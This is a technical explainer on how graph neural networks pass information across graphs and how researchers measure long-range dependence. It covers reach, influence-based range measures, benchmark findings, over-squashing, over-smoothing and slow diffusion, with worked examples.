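# Inspecting graph neural networks for long-range dependencies

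## How message passing moves information across a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and the links between pairs of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds. In an electricity grid, they are substations and power lines, and in a bank's records, they may be customers and the payments between them. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, describes GNNs as the architecture of choice for such data in fields from molecular modelling to recommendation systems and transport networks.

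In a graph neural network (GNN), each node holds a vector of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of its direct neighbours, so information from more distant nodes arrives only after several updates. A prediction that depends on inputs several links away has a long-range, or non-local, dependency. In Joshi's example, proteins fold through interactions between residues (the units of the protein chain) that can lie far apart, so a model that uses only a residue's neighbours can get the shape wrong. Researchers try to find long-range dependencies by inspecting trained models, and their methods all build on the way nodes update their vectors.

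### The update rule

A graph has a set of nodes $V$. Each node $v$ starts with a feature vector $x_v$ that describes it, such as an atom's element and the number of hydrogens attached to it. The direct neighbours of $v$ form the set $\mathcal{N}(v)$. The hop distance $d(u,v)$ between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them, so two carbons on opposite sides of a benzene ring are three hops apart.

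The network sets $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$ and then runs a number of layers. In each layer, every node goes through the same operations:

$$m_{u \to v}^{(\ell)} = \psi\big(h_v^{(\ell)}, h_u^{(\ell)}, e_{uv}\big) \quad \text{for each } u \in \mathcal{N}(v)$$

$$m_v^{(\ell)} = \bigoplus_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} m_{u \to v}^{(\ell)}$$

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \phi\big(h_v^{(\ell)}, m_v^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $\ell$ layers. The top line builds a message from each neighbour $u$, using both nodes' vectors and any features $e_{uv}$ of the link, such as the bond type. The operator $\bigoplus$ combines the messages in a way that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), because the nodes of a graph have no natural order. The bottom line computes the new vector from the old one and the combined message. The functions $\psi$ and $\phi$ are usually small neural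 networks with learned weights that all nodes share.

In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) gave this scheme its common form and showed that at least eight earlier models were instances of it. Some textbook algorithms also fit the scheme, including Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest distances from a source node. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) work with this algorithm in *MINAR*. Each message is a neighbour's current distance estimate plus the length of the link, the aggregation takes the minimum, and the update stores the result as the node's new estimate.

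### Why L layers reach L hops

Take five nodes in a line, A–B–C–D–E, each holding one number. In every layer a node replaces its number with the sum of its own and its neighbours'. Start with 1 at E and 0 elsewhere:

| Layers run | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

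Node A is four hops from E, and its number stays at 0 until the fourth layer. With three layers, the starting value at E cannot affect the result at A.

The general argument is by induction. Before the first layer, each node's vector depends only on that node's input. Suppose that after $\ell$ layers every node's vector depends only on inputs at most $\ell$ hops away. The next layer mixes in the vectors of direct neighbours, which depend on inputs at most $\ell + 1$ hops from the node. After $L$ layers the limit is therefore $L$ hops. This limit is the model's reach, the greatest hop distance from which the architecture allows an input to affect an output.

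Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability is not enough*, proves a version of the statement that covers more designs. If every path of computation from an input to an output crosses a link at most $T$ times, and all other operations work on one node at a time, then the output at $v$ is independent of every input more than $T$ hops away. Branches add to this distance only if the model runs them one after another. A layer count may understate a model's reach if the condition on the other operations fails. A normalisation step that averages over all the nodes of a graph breaks that condition, and so do input features computed from the whole graph beforehand.

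An audit can rule out a dependency with certainty only when the node lies beyond the model's reach. A two-layer local model, for example, cannot have used a node five hops away, and no experiment is needed to establish this. He and colleagues therefore score their two-layer network only on nodes within two steps of the source. When a task needs information from beyond the model's reach, the failure is called under-reaching. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes it as nearly binary, in that enough layers fix it completely, while too few can make performance collapse rather than decline gradually.

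Bianchi's result does not determine whether, or how much, a node within reach affects the output. After four layers in the example, A's number equals $9a + 12b + 9c + 4d + e$, where the letters are the five starting values. E is within reach, but its starting value has only 1/35 of the total weight. An input's influence is how much it changes the output of a trained model, and this is a separate quantity that has to be measured.

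In physical systems, it helps to convert hops into lengths. *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks* (2026) links fluid particles that lie within a cutoff radius and estimates the reach as the number of layers times that radius. Its model has five layers and a cutoff of one third of the flow's integral scale (roughly the size of the largest eddies), so its reach is about 1.7 times that scale.

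### Predictions for a node and for a whole graph

In a node-level task, the model makes a prediction for each node, such as the topic of a document in a citation network or the force on an atom. It computes the prediction at $v$ from the final vector $h_v^{(L)}$, so the reach argument applies directly.

In a graph-level task, the model gives one answer for the entire graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. A readout function $R$ combines all the final node vectors into $\hat{y} = R(\{h_v^{(L)} : v \in V\})$ and, like the aggregation step, ignores their order. Every node can affect the answer, even in a model with a single layer. A graph-level task is therefore long-range when distant nodes interact, meaning that the effect of changing one node's features depends on the features of the other.

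If the readout adds up one score per node, two nodes can interact only when both are within $L$ hops of the same node, which may be one of the two. They can therefore be at most $2L$ hops apart. If a further network processes the sum, any two nodes can interact, but nodes more than $2L$ hops apart do so only through the sum. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) looks at pairs of nodes in graph-level tasks because the sensitivity of a single output to each node alone contains no information about pairs.

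### Three ways to extend the reach

The simplest way to reach distant nodes is to add layers. A model needs at least $r$ layers to bring in information from $r$ hops away, and each layer also applies another nonlinear transformation. *HOPPER* (2026) identifies this coupling of distance and processing as a reason deep GNNs are hard to train. Designers can reuse one set of weights at every step, as Gilmer and colleagues did with three to eight steps, or keep updating until the vectors stop changing, in which case the number of layers no longer limits the range. *When Does Global Attention Help?* (2025) describes over-smoothing in deep models, in which repeated averaging leaves the vectors of different nodes nearly indistinguishable. Deep models can also suffer from over-squashing, a loss of sensitivity to distant inputs when many messages have to share vectors of fixed size.

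**Added links and virtual nodes.** A designer can instead shorten the distances. Gilmer and colleagues tried adding a special type of link between unbonded atoms and, separately, a "master" node linked to every atom. They trained on QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules, and gave the model the bonds but no spatial positions. Averaged over 13 properties, the plain model's error was 3.47 times the level chemists regard as accurate. The extra links reduced this to 2.90 times, and the master node reduced it to 2.62.

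The same experiments suggest that reach alone does not explain those gains. A more elaborate readout, with no new links, brought the error to 2.57. QM9 molecules also have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, so with three to eight steps many pairs of atoms were already within reach. New links can still help such pairs by shortening the route between them.

The master node is now usually called a virtual node. It gathers the vectors of all nodes in one layer and passes the result back in the next, so any two nodes are at most two hops apart through it. The standard version takes a plain average of the vectors. For this version, Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Virtual Nodes* that, over two layers, a node's response to a small change at another node is described by the same function for every node more than two hops away. The virtual node can therefore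 transmit a change from a distant node, but it doesn't let the model favour one distant node over another. An auditor should still count hops on the original graph, because almost no nodes are far apart on the altered one.

**Attention over all nodes.** A graph transformer lets every node take messages from every other in a single layer. In its simplest form the update is

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \sum_{u \in V} w_{vu}\, W_V h_u^{(\ell)}, \qquad w_{vu} = \frac{\exp\big(W_Q h_v^{(\ell)} \cdot W_K h_u^{(\ell)}\big)}{\sum_{u' \in V} \exp\big(W_Q h_v^{(\ell)} \cdot W_K h_{u'}^{(\ell)}\big)}$$

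The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned during training. The weight $w_{vu}$ is the share of node $u$ in the new vector of node $v$. It depends on both nodes' current vectors, and the shares for each $v$ add up to 1. Joshi points out that this is message passing on a graph in which every pair of nodes is linked, because the sum runs over all of $V$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(v)$. Every node can therefore receive information from every other node in one layer, so under-reaching cannot occur.

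Global attention needs memory that grows with the square of the number of nodes. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), graph transformers perform clearly better on small graphs where global structure matters, such as molecules, but are awkward to use on large sparse ones. Many designs combine global attention with message passing. GraphGPS, which runs local message-passing and global attention branches in parallel in each layer, has become the usual backbone, according to *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026).

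The boundaries between these designs are loose. *Adaptive Depth Aggregation in Graph Transformers for Long-Range Graph Reasoning* (2026) also mentions operators that collect from several distances within one layer. In *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) make a useful distinction, across more than 200 architectures, between where information moves and what moves. If each message uses only the two nodes it joins and each update uses only one node, where information moves limits what a layer can depend on.

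### What an audit asks

Auditing a model for long-range dependence means checking which distant inputs it uses, what route their information takes, what rule turns them into a prediction, and whether that use is right for the task. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

In Bianchi's Marked PathCopy task, a line of nodes contains a marked source with one of five class labels, a marked query node some distance away, and three marked distractors with unrelated labels. The model must output the source's label at the query. Suppose the source is six hops to the left of the query and a distractor is six hops to the right. If altering inputs six hops away changes the model's answer, that doesn't show which of the two nodes the model relies on. Bianchi warns that a model can use information from the correct distances but the wrong nodes. If the model has a virtual node, the label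 may have reached the query along the line or through the virtual node. The model may also copy the source's label, or it may output the most common label among the marked nodes, which is sometimes correct.

He and colleagues found a network that had learned an unexpected rule. They trained it to compute shortest distances and, in parallel, to carry out breadth-first search, which finds the nodes reachable from the source. The network learned to derive reachability from the distances. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the distances stay reliable on the user's graphs.

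The consequences of missing long-range dependencies depend on the application. A chemist simulating a large molecule needs forces that respond to distant atoms, and *When Does Global Attention Help?* describes local message passing as often inadequate for such interactions in large atomic systems. If the model ignores them, the simulated molecule may settle into a shape that the real one never takes. In a power grid, line failures are rare, so a model that forecasts overloads from nearby demand can look accurate until a line fails and its load shifts at once to other lines, some of them far from the fault.

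The lender has the opposite problem. If a credit model links applicants to their contacts, two layers are enough to bring in data from the contacts of contacts, and an applicant's score could drop because a stranger missed payments. United States law entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, so the lender has to know whether the model has this dependency, and probably wants to remove it.

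Which of these questions an auditor can answer depends on where they look. Altering inputs and watching the output shows which nodes a prediction depends on, but reveals little about the rule. The internal vectors $h_v^{(\ell)}$ show what information has reached a node by a given layer, though later layers may not use it. To recover the rule, the auditor has to trace the connections between neurons, which form a different graph from the one the model takes as input, a difference He and colleagues stress. Because all nodes share the same weights, a single neuron has a separate activation for every node of the input graph. Identifying the neurons behind a behaviour therefore does not by itself identify the distant atom, substation or person whose data activated them.

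## Measuring how far a prediction's dependence extends

A model's reach determines which nodes can affect a prediction, and influence measures how much each one does. A large graph has thousands of influences for every prediction, so researchers summarize them with a single number, the range, which measures how far away they are.

### Influence as a derivative

Let $s_v$ be one number that the model computes for node $v$, such as the force on an atom or the margin by which the winning class beats the runner-up. Bianchi defines the influence of node $u$ on it as

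$$a_v(u) = \left\| \frac{\partial s_v}{\partial x_u} \right\|_2$$

The derivative has one entry for each feature of $u$, and the double bars denote the length of that vector. If the influence is 3, moving the features of $u$ by 0.01 in the most sensitive direction changes the output by about 0.03. Bamberger and colleagues instead sum the absolute values of the derivatives over all input features and all outputs of a node. Both measures ignore the sign, so an input that lowers the output counts as much as one that raises it.

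The units of the features also affect the measured influences. Suppose a road junction's features include the speed limit and the average length of the roads that meet there. Recording the length in kilometres instead of metres makes the prediction's derivative with respect to length 1,000 times larger, and the influences may then reflect little besides road length.

Some features, such as whether an atom is carbon or nitrogen, cannot change by a small amount. Bamberger and colleagues found that the standard input step for the molecules they studied looked up a learned vector for each integer code, an operation that has no derivative with respect to the code. They replaced the codes with one-hot vectors, in which every possible value has its own entry and the entry for the actual value is 1. This gives a derivative, but it describes the response to an impossible change, such as making an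 atom slightly less carbon and slightly more nitrogen. Bianchi instead swaps a discrete feature for another value that the task allows and takes the absolute change in $s_v$ as the influence. A chemist can interpret such a swap, though the result depends on which replacement the auditor picks.

### Why only one formula fits

Bamberger and colleagues derived their range from properties that any such number should have. They began with linear tasks and one feature per node, so that the correct output at $u$ is a weighted sum $y_u = \sum_v L_{uv} x_v$. The weight $L_{uv}$ is the derivative of the output at $u$ with respect to the input at $v$, and its absolute value is the influence. They required the following of the range $\rho_u$ at node $u$:

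- Only the information that $u$ receives counts.
- If $u$ copies the input of a single node $v$, the range equals the distance $d(u,v)$.
- If two tasks have no pair of interacting nodes in common, the range of their sum is the sum of their ranges.
- Multiplying every weight by $\alpha$ multiplies the range by $|\alpha|$.

These requirements leave one possibility. Any linear task is a sum of single interactions, each of which copies one node's input to one node's output with some weight. No two of them share a pair, so their ranges add up. Interactions that end at other nodes contribute nothing. Each of the rest contributes its distance multiplied by the size of its weight:

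$$\rho_u = \sum_{v \in V} |L_{uv}|\, d(u,v)$$

The drawback is that many short interactions produce a large range. A node that adds up the inputs of ten direct neighbours gets a range of 10, the same as a node that copies one input from ten hops away. Bamberger and colleagues therefore replaced the last two requirements with an averaging rule. If two tasks share no pair, the range of $\alpha L^1 + \beta L^2$ must be the average of their ranges, with weights proportional to $|\alpha|$ and $|\beta|$. The formula that results is

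$$\hat\rho_u = \frac{\sum_{v} |L_{uv}|\, d(u,v)}{\sum_{v} |L_{uv}|}$$

This normalised version is the average distance weighted by influence, or the mean range. As printed, the averaging rule omits the condition that both tasks must have the same total influence at $u$. Without this condition, doubling all the weights of one task while halving $\alpha$ would leave the combined task unchanged but alter the range the rule gives.

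A trained GNN is not linear, so Bamberger and colleagues extend both formulas by replacing the weights $L_{uv}$ with the network's derivatives. This amounts to measuring the best linear approximation of the network around a given input. The extension is a reasonable definition, but it does not follow from the uniqueness theorem, which covers only the linear case. Because the derivatives depend on the input, the same model can have a different range on every input. Researchers usually average the range over the nodes of a graph and then over the graphs of a dataset.

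The range can be far below the reach. For example, three tasks on a long line of nodes can all need a reach of five hops but have different ranges. If the output is the mean of the inputs exactly five hops away, the range is 5. If it is the mean of all inputs within five hops, the range is 30/11, or about 2.7. If every node repeatedly averages with its neighbours for five rounds, most of the weight stays on nearby nodes, and Bamberger and colleagues report a range of 1.33 for their version of this task. They trained linear networks of different depths on it. As the depth increased, the error fell and the range of the trained network approached 1.33. This supports using a model's range to estimate the task's range when the model solves the task almost perfectly, which models rarely do on real data.

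### The radius that holds most of the influence

Bianchi summarises the same influences with a radius. Divide each influence on $v$ by their total, so that the shares $p_v(u)$ add up to 1. For a fraction $q$, such as 0.9,

$$R_q(v) = \min\Big\{ r : \sum_{u:\, d(u,v) \le r} p_v(u) \ge q \Big\}$$

$R_{90}$ is the smallest number of hops within which at least 90% of the influence lies. For a local model, it cannot exceed the reach.

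A path of five nodes, a–b–c–d–e, shows how the numbers differ. In each step every node takes the mean of itself and its direct neighbours. After one step, a holds $(a+b)/2$ and b holds $(a+b+c)/3$. The second step averages these two, which gives a the value

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{a+b}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{a+b+c}{3} = \tfrac{5}{12}a + \tfrac{5}{12}b + \tfrac{1}{6}c$$

The coefficients are the influences on a. Their mean range is $\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 2 = 0.75$. Nodes a and b together hold only 83% of the influence, so $R_{90}$ is 2. Further steps give:

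| Steps | Influence of a | b | c | d | e | Reach | Mean range | $R_{90}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 2/12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 25/72 | 29/72 | 14/72 | 4/72 | 0 | 3 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 4 | 133/432 | 161/432 | 94/432 | 36/432 | 8/432 | 4 | 1.13 | 3 |

The third step brings in node d and raises the mean range, but 94% of the influence still lies within two hops, so $R_{90}$ does not change. With a 95% threshold, it would already have risen to 3. After the fourth step, the share within two hops is 89.8%, just under the 90% threshold, and $R_{90}$ jumps.

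$R_q$ does not satisfy the averaging rule. Suppose a prediction takes 95% of its influence from its own node and 5% from a node ten hops away. The mean range is 0.5 and $R_{90}$ is 0. Neither number would help an auditor find one distant bank customer who influenced a refused loan. The distance profile, which lists the share of influence at each hop distance, would show the 5% at ten hops. It is safer to look at the profile first and use the range only to compare models.

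### Predictions for a whole graph

The range of a graph-level task has to describe interactions between pairs of nodes. Bamberger and colleagues measure the strength of each interaction with the mixed second derivative of the output $y$:

$$\hat\eta_u = \frac{\sum_{v} \left| \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_u \partial x_v} \right| d(u,v)}{\sum_{v} \left| \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_u \partial x_v} \right|}$$

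For $y = 3x_a x_b + x_a x_e$ on the five-node path, the mixed derivative is 3 for a and b, which are one hop apart, and 1 for a and e, which are four hops apart. The range at a is $(3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 4)/4 = 1.75$. If $y$ is a sum of separate scores for each node, no two nodes interact and the range is 0, however large the graph.

Second derivatives take a lot of computation on large graphs with many features, so for real molecules Bamberger and colleagues instead used the first-derivative range of the node vectors just before the readout. In a synthetic test, this range and the second-derivative range had followed similar trends during training.

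### The Long Range Graph Benchmark

Researchers have mostly tested long-range designs on the datasets from *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (2022). That paper cautions that a task on a large graph is not necessarily long-range, because the information it needs may lie within a small radius. For years, the main evidence that the benchmark's tasks were long-range was that graph transformers scored higher on them than message-passing models. Later work narrowed that gap considerably by tuning the message-passing models better.

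Bamberger and colleagues measured the ranges directly, in six architectures. In the VOCSuperpixels dataset, each graph is an image cut into regions. Bordering regions share a link, and the model labels the object in each region. In the two Peptides datasets, each graph is a peptide (a short protein chain), and the model predicts properties of the whole molecule. The results for a simple message-passing model (GCN) and for GraphGPS, which adds global attention, were:

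| | VOCSuperpixels | Peptides-func |
|---|---|---|
| Mean range of GCN | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| Mean range of GraphGPS | 9.15 | 19.08 |
| Average hop distance between nodes | 10.74 | 20.89 |
| Average diameter (longest shortest path) | 27.62 | 56.99 |

On VOCSuperpixels, all the plain message-passing models settled at a range of two to three hops and the two attention models at around ten. Models with a larger range also made better predictions, so Bamberger and colleagues consider the task long-range to some degree. On Peptides, by contrast, the message-passing models stayed near one hop and performed best, while the attention models had much larger ranges and performed worst. Adding a virtual node increased the range but improved performance little or not at all. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that the Peptides tasks are largely local, even though their graphs have larger diameters than those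 in VOCSuperpixels.

The measurement makes it hard to keep treating Peptides as a standard test of long-range ability, but it doesn't quite prove that the tasks are local. The measured ranges exclude the readout, so they miss any interaction between distant parts of a peptide that the final layers compute. Some later models with long-range connections also scored higher on Peptides-func. Bamberger and colleagues point out that these models also have a strong built-in preference for nearby nodes, and suggest that how information travels explains their success better than how far it travels. The six architectures also differ in many ways besides range, so a correlation between range and accuracy is only a rough guide to what a task needs.

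A large range in an attention model also needs careful interpretation, because it can come from averaging over all nodes. On both datasets, GraphGPS has a range close to the average distance between nodes, and a model that gave every node equal weight would have a range exactly equal to that average. Bamberger and colleagues conjecture that the attention is nearly uniform. If so, the range of 19 hops on Peptides reflects a global average, and no particular distant atom matters much.

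They also checked whether attention models always have a large range, which would make their range useless as evidence about a task. On Cora, a citation network in which a model can predict a paper's topic from nearby papers, a graph transformer's range started large and fell to about one hop during training, before the model began to overfit. Attention models can therefore become local when that helps with the task.

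### City road networks

*Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning*, by Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), introduces a task whose dependencies extend to a known distance. Their City-Networks dataset contains the road maps of Paris, Shanghai, Los Angeles and London. The nodes are junctions, between 114,000 and 569,000 per city, and the links are road segments. For each junction, they computed the shortest distance by road to every other junction within 16 hops and kept the largest distance. They then split the junctions into ten equal groups by this value, and the model must predict each junction's group.

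All the graph models in their main comparison improved as the number of layers rose from 2 to 16. On Cora and on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network, extra layers made the models worse. Liang and colleagues then computed the mean range by hop distance, a special case of the normalised formula above:

| Model | Paris | Shanghai | Los Angeles | Cora | ogbn-arxiv | VOCSuperpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
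| GCN, 16 layers | 4.86 | 5.55 | 5.36 | 2.56 | 1.34 | 3.38 |
| GCNII, 16 layers | 3.62 | 3.64 | 3.68 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| GraphGPS, 16 layers | 8.18 | 7.88 | 7.92 | 2.65 | out of memory | 7.14 |
| GCN, 64 layers | 8.61 | 10.21 | 9.64 | 5.17 | not measured | 7.06 |

With 16 layers, every model has a larger range on the city datasets than on the others, though sometimes only slightly. The range of GCNII, a variant of GCN designed for many layers, is barely larger on Paris than on ogbn-arxiv.

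The ranges are well below 16, but the models may still be using the distant junctions. A model that added up the road lengths along the route to the farthest junction would depend on the whole route, and its mean range would be about half the route's length, or roughly eight hops.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Increasing GCN's depth from 16 to 64 layers nearly doubled its range in all three cities, although the labels were the same and the extra depth caused over-smoothing. The 64-layer model has a larger range on Cora than the 16-layer model has in Paris. Liang and colleagues accept that the architecture biases any estimate of the task's range, and they compare datasets only at equal depth. A range describes a particular trained model, so a statement such as "this task has a range of five hops" means little unless it names the model.

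Liang and colleagues add up the influences at each distance instead of averaging them. In a street grid, the number of junctions exactly $h$ hops away grows in proportion to $h$, so if a single distant junction mattered, averaging would shrink its influence by a factor of about $h$. But with a sum, hundreds of negligible influences at a large distance can add up to a substantial total and raise the range of a model that doesn't rely on any particular distant junction.

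A further limitation of City-Networks is that the model is trained and tested on the same map. In *Global Communication or Graph-Specific Memory?*, Shirzad and Sutherland (2026) examined models in which all nodes write to and then read from a shared summary of fixed size, such as a virtual node. If the graph never changes, this summary is constant once training ends. In four models, they replaced the writing step with the recorded summary and got the same outputs up to rounding. They then trained models that learned the summary directly, with no information from the nodes. They found no clear difference in accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons on benchmarks such as Cora and PubMed, and they report similar performance on three of the City-Networks maps. High accuracy on one fixed graph therefore cannot establish that a model needed global communication.

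The recorded summary also reveals a gap in the definition of influence. The original model and its copy make identical predictions on the only graph they will ever be given. Distant inputs influence each of the original's predictions through the summary, but their influence in the copy is zero because its summary is a constant. The two models differ only if someone changes the map. An auditor who expects changes, such as a closed road, needs the derivative. The range alone does not show whether the task required distant information.

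### Where influence and range mislead

A derivative is zero wherever a function is flat, even if a larger change in the input would change the output. If a node in the Bellman-Ford algorithm receives distance estimates of 5 km and 7 km, it keeps the smaller, so the derivative with respect to the larger one is zero. If a new road cut the larger estimate to 4 km, though, the output would change. Predicted probabilities also become nearly flat when a model is confident. The derivative of a class probability $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. Measured this way, a confident model would seem to depend on almost nothing, so auditors should differentiate the scores before they are converted to probabilities.

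Second derivatives vanish even more easily. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the rest of the network is linear, the whole network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when distant nodes interact strongly. Bamberger and colleagues used a smooth alternative to ReLU in their graph-level experiments.

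Replacing inputs with real alternatives solves part of this problem, provided the changes are large enough to leave the flat region. It can still fail when either of two inputs is enough to maintain the output. If the output is the larger of two values and both are 1, lowering either one changes nothing, and only a test that lowers both reveals the dependence. Changing inputs together can also hide a dependence that changing them separately would reveal. Liang and colleagues give the example of an output $x_u - x_w$, where each input has an influence of 1 but raising both by the same amount has no effect. They prove that exact cancellation has probability zero in a message-passing network with random initial weights, but this offers little reassurance about a trained one.

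A derivative may also measure sensitivity to input changes that never occur. In RingTransfer, a synthetic task, a node must predict the label of the node opposite it on a ring, and all the other nodes have the same features in every example. Liang and colleagues trained three models on 16-node rings, and all three reached perfect accuracy. For GCN and GraphSAGE, both local models, influence peaked strongly at eight hops, where the source node lies. Exphormer, which uses a virtual node and added links, had more influence at the first few hops, although the nodes there carry no information about the label. Liang and colleagues attribute this to its altered graph. Replacing inputs only with values that can occur in the task would avoid counting sensitivity to features that never change.

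The formulas work with any definition of distance, such as hop count or resistance distance, and the choice can change the result. Resistance distance is the electrical resistance between two nodes when every link is a one-ohm resistor. On a simple chain it equals the number of hops, but it gets smaller as more routes connect the two nodes. For example, opposite atoms in a benzene ring are three hops apart but have a resistance distance of 1.5, because current can flow both ways around the ring.

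On VOCSuperpixels, where a region has 5.65 neighbours on average, Bamberger and colleagues found that every model's range fell below 1 when they measured distance by resistance instead of hops, even for the attention models that had reached about ten hops. After the first epoch of training, the pure transformer had a much larger hop range than GINE, a message-passing model, but the same resistance range. Peptides are almost chains, so the two distances gave similar results there. Resistance suits questions about how easily a signal can travel through a local model. Hops are easier to interpret for an auditor who wants to know whether a prediction used a stranger's payment history.

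Two models can have the same range but depend on different nodes. In the earlier Marked PathCopy example, the source and a distractor are each six hops from the query. One model copies the source and another copies the distractor. Both have a mean range and an $R_{90}$ of 6, and their full distance profiles are also the same, because a profile groups nodes by distance without identifying them. If the two labels agree, the models also give the same answer. Bianchi therefore supplements the range with targeted changes to the input. A correct model's answer should change when only the source's label is changed, but not when only the distractor's is.

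## Why a model that can reach distant nodes may not use them

A trained model often relies on a much smaller neighbourhood than it can reach, and the remedy depends on the cause. Extra layers can help a model whose reach is too short, but they hurt a model that already packs too many messages into each vector.

Researchers have often confused these causes with one another. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025) identifies nine common beliefs about these causes and related problems, and uses simple counterexamples to show that none of the beliefs holds in general.

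### Over-squashing

Alon and Yahav introduced the term over-squashing in 2021 for the problem of fitting information from a rapidly growing number of nodes into a vector of fixed size. In a large tree where every node has three neighbours, each node has 1,536 others exactly ten hops away. After ten layers, information from all of them has to fit into a single vector of perhaps 64 numbers, and the number of nodes doubles with each further hop.

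The problem also shows up in the derivative that defines influence. Suppose each layer combines the neighbours' messages with fixed weights $a_{vu}$, and the learned functions magnify a small change by at most a factor $c$ per layer. For a node $u$ exactly $L$ hops from $v$, the chain rule gives

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial x_u} \right\| \le c^L \,(A^L)_{vu}$$

where $A$ is the matrix of the weights. The entry $(A^L)_{vu}$ multiplies the weights along each shortest path from $u$ to $v$ and adds up the results. If every node in the tree averages itself and its three neighbours, each weight is 1/4 and only one path joins any two nodes. At ten hops the bound is then $c^{10}$ divided by about a million. Training can offset some of this by making $c$ larger, so small weights alone don't prove that the influence is small.

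In *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (2021), Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues connected this derivative to the shape of the graph. They gave each link a curvature, which is lower when fewer short loops connect the neighbourhoods of its two ends. In a tree whose nodes each have $d$ neighbours, the curvature is $-2 + 4/d$, so it is 0 on a line and approaches −2 as the branching increases. They proved that links with strongly negative curvature can limit how much influence passes, and attributed over-squashing to them.

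From then on, the term had two meanings. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica recommend replacing it with "computational bottleneck" and "topological bottleneck". A computational bottleneck is the number of messages that feed into a node's vector, counting a node once for each route its information takes. A topological bottleneck is a narrow passage in the graph itself, such as a single power line between two regions.

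A model can have one bottleneck without the other. In a large square grid, only 221 nodes lie within ten hops of a given node, counting the node itself, but more than a million ten-step walks end at that node. It therefore receives a very large number of messages even though the grid has no narrow passage. A hub with 10,000 direct neighbours overloads its vector after one layer, even without a long-range dependency. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica also argue from electrical resistance, which they say grows between opposite corners of a grid in proportion to its side length. It grows only with the logarithm of the side length, but the number of walks is enough to support their point.

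The distinction affects which fix to choose. Adding links can widen a narrow passage, but if the number of layers stays the same, the added links also bring more messages into each vector. Removing messages reduces how much each vector has to store, but it can cut off distant nodes.

### Over-smoothing

Over-smoothing makes the vectors of different nodes nearly identical, and it can happen while distant inputs have plenty of influence. Take the earlier path a–b–c–d–e, in which every node repeatedly takes the mean of itself and its neighbours. With enough steps, all five nodes approach the same value:

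$$\frac{2a + 3b + 3c + 3d + 2e}{13}$$

The mean range at a is now 2 hops, up from 1.13 after four steps. The model takes in more from the far end of the path, but it can no longer produce different outputs for different nodes.

Not all deep networks behave this way. A common measure of over-smoothing is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences between the vectors of linked nodes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica computed it on the citation network Cora as they added layers. GCN's energy collapsed, but the energy of GIN, which sums neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, grew rapidly. GCN's energy also grew when they doubled its weights. After they divided the energy by the overall size of the vectors, GCN's curve was essentially flat with either set of weights. Its vectors had mainly been shrinking or growing, which doesn't by itself make nodes harder to tell apart.

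Over-smoothing may not reduce accuracy either. If the vectors of each class collapse to a separate point, the energy falls but a classifier can still separate the classes perfectly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica also cite an experiment in which GCN lost accuracy with depth both with and without a bias term (a learned constant added in each layer), although the energy collapsed in only one version. Deep networks can fail because of overfitting or because the training signal fades through the layers, so a drop in accuracy is poor evidence of over-smoothing.

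### Slow diffusion

Repeated averaging also spreads information slowly. If every node on a long line replaces its value with the mean of its two neighbours' values at each step, then after $T$ steps the weight of input $u$ at node $v$ equals the probability that a random walker starting at $v$ ends at $u$. The walker moves one hop left or right with equal chance at each step, so many steps cancel out. Its average squared distance from the start is exactly $T$, so its typical distance is about $\sqrt{T}$, or about 5 hops after 25 steps and 10 hops after 100. Doubling the range therefore takes about four times as many steps.

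Bianchi proves this scaling for any mixture of averaging steps with non-negative weights, on graphs where random walks spread in this ordinary way. On other graphs they spread faster or slower. In the three-neighbour tree, a walker moves outwards two times out of three and gets about ten hops away in 30 steps, compared with five or six on a line. Slow diffusion is therefore mainly a problem on the line. Over-squashing is much worse in the tree, because influence is divided among many more nodes.

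Many models add part of the original input back at every step:

$$H_{t+1} = \beta S H_t + (1-\beta) X$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs, $S$ averages over neighbours, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the updates run until nothing changes, the result combines walks with a typical length of $1/(1-\beta)$. For $\beta = 0.995$ this is 200 steps, so a model that stops after 20 updates loses most of the intended range.

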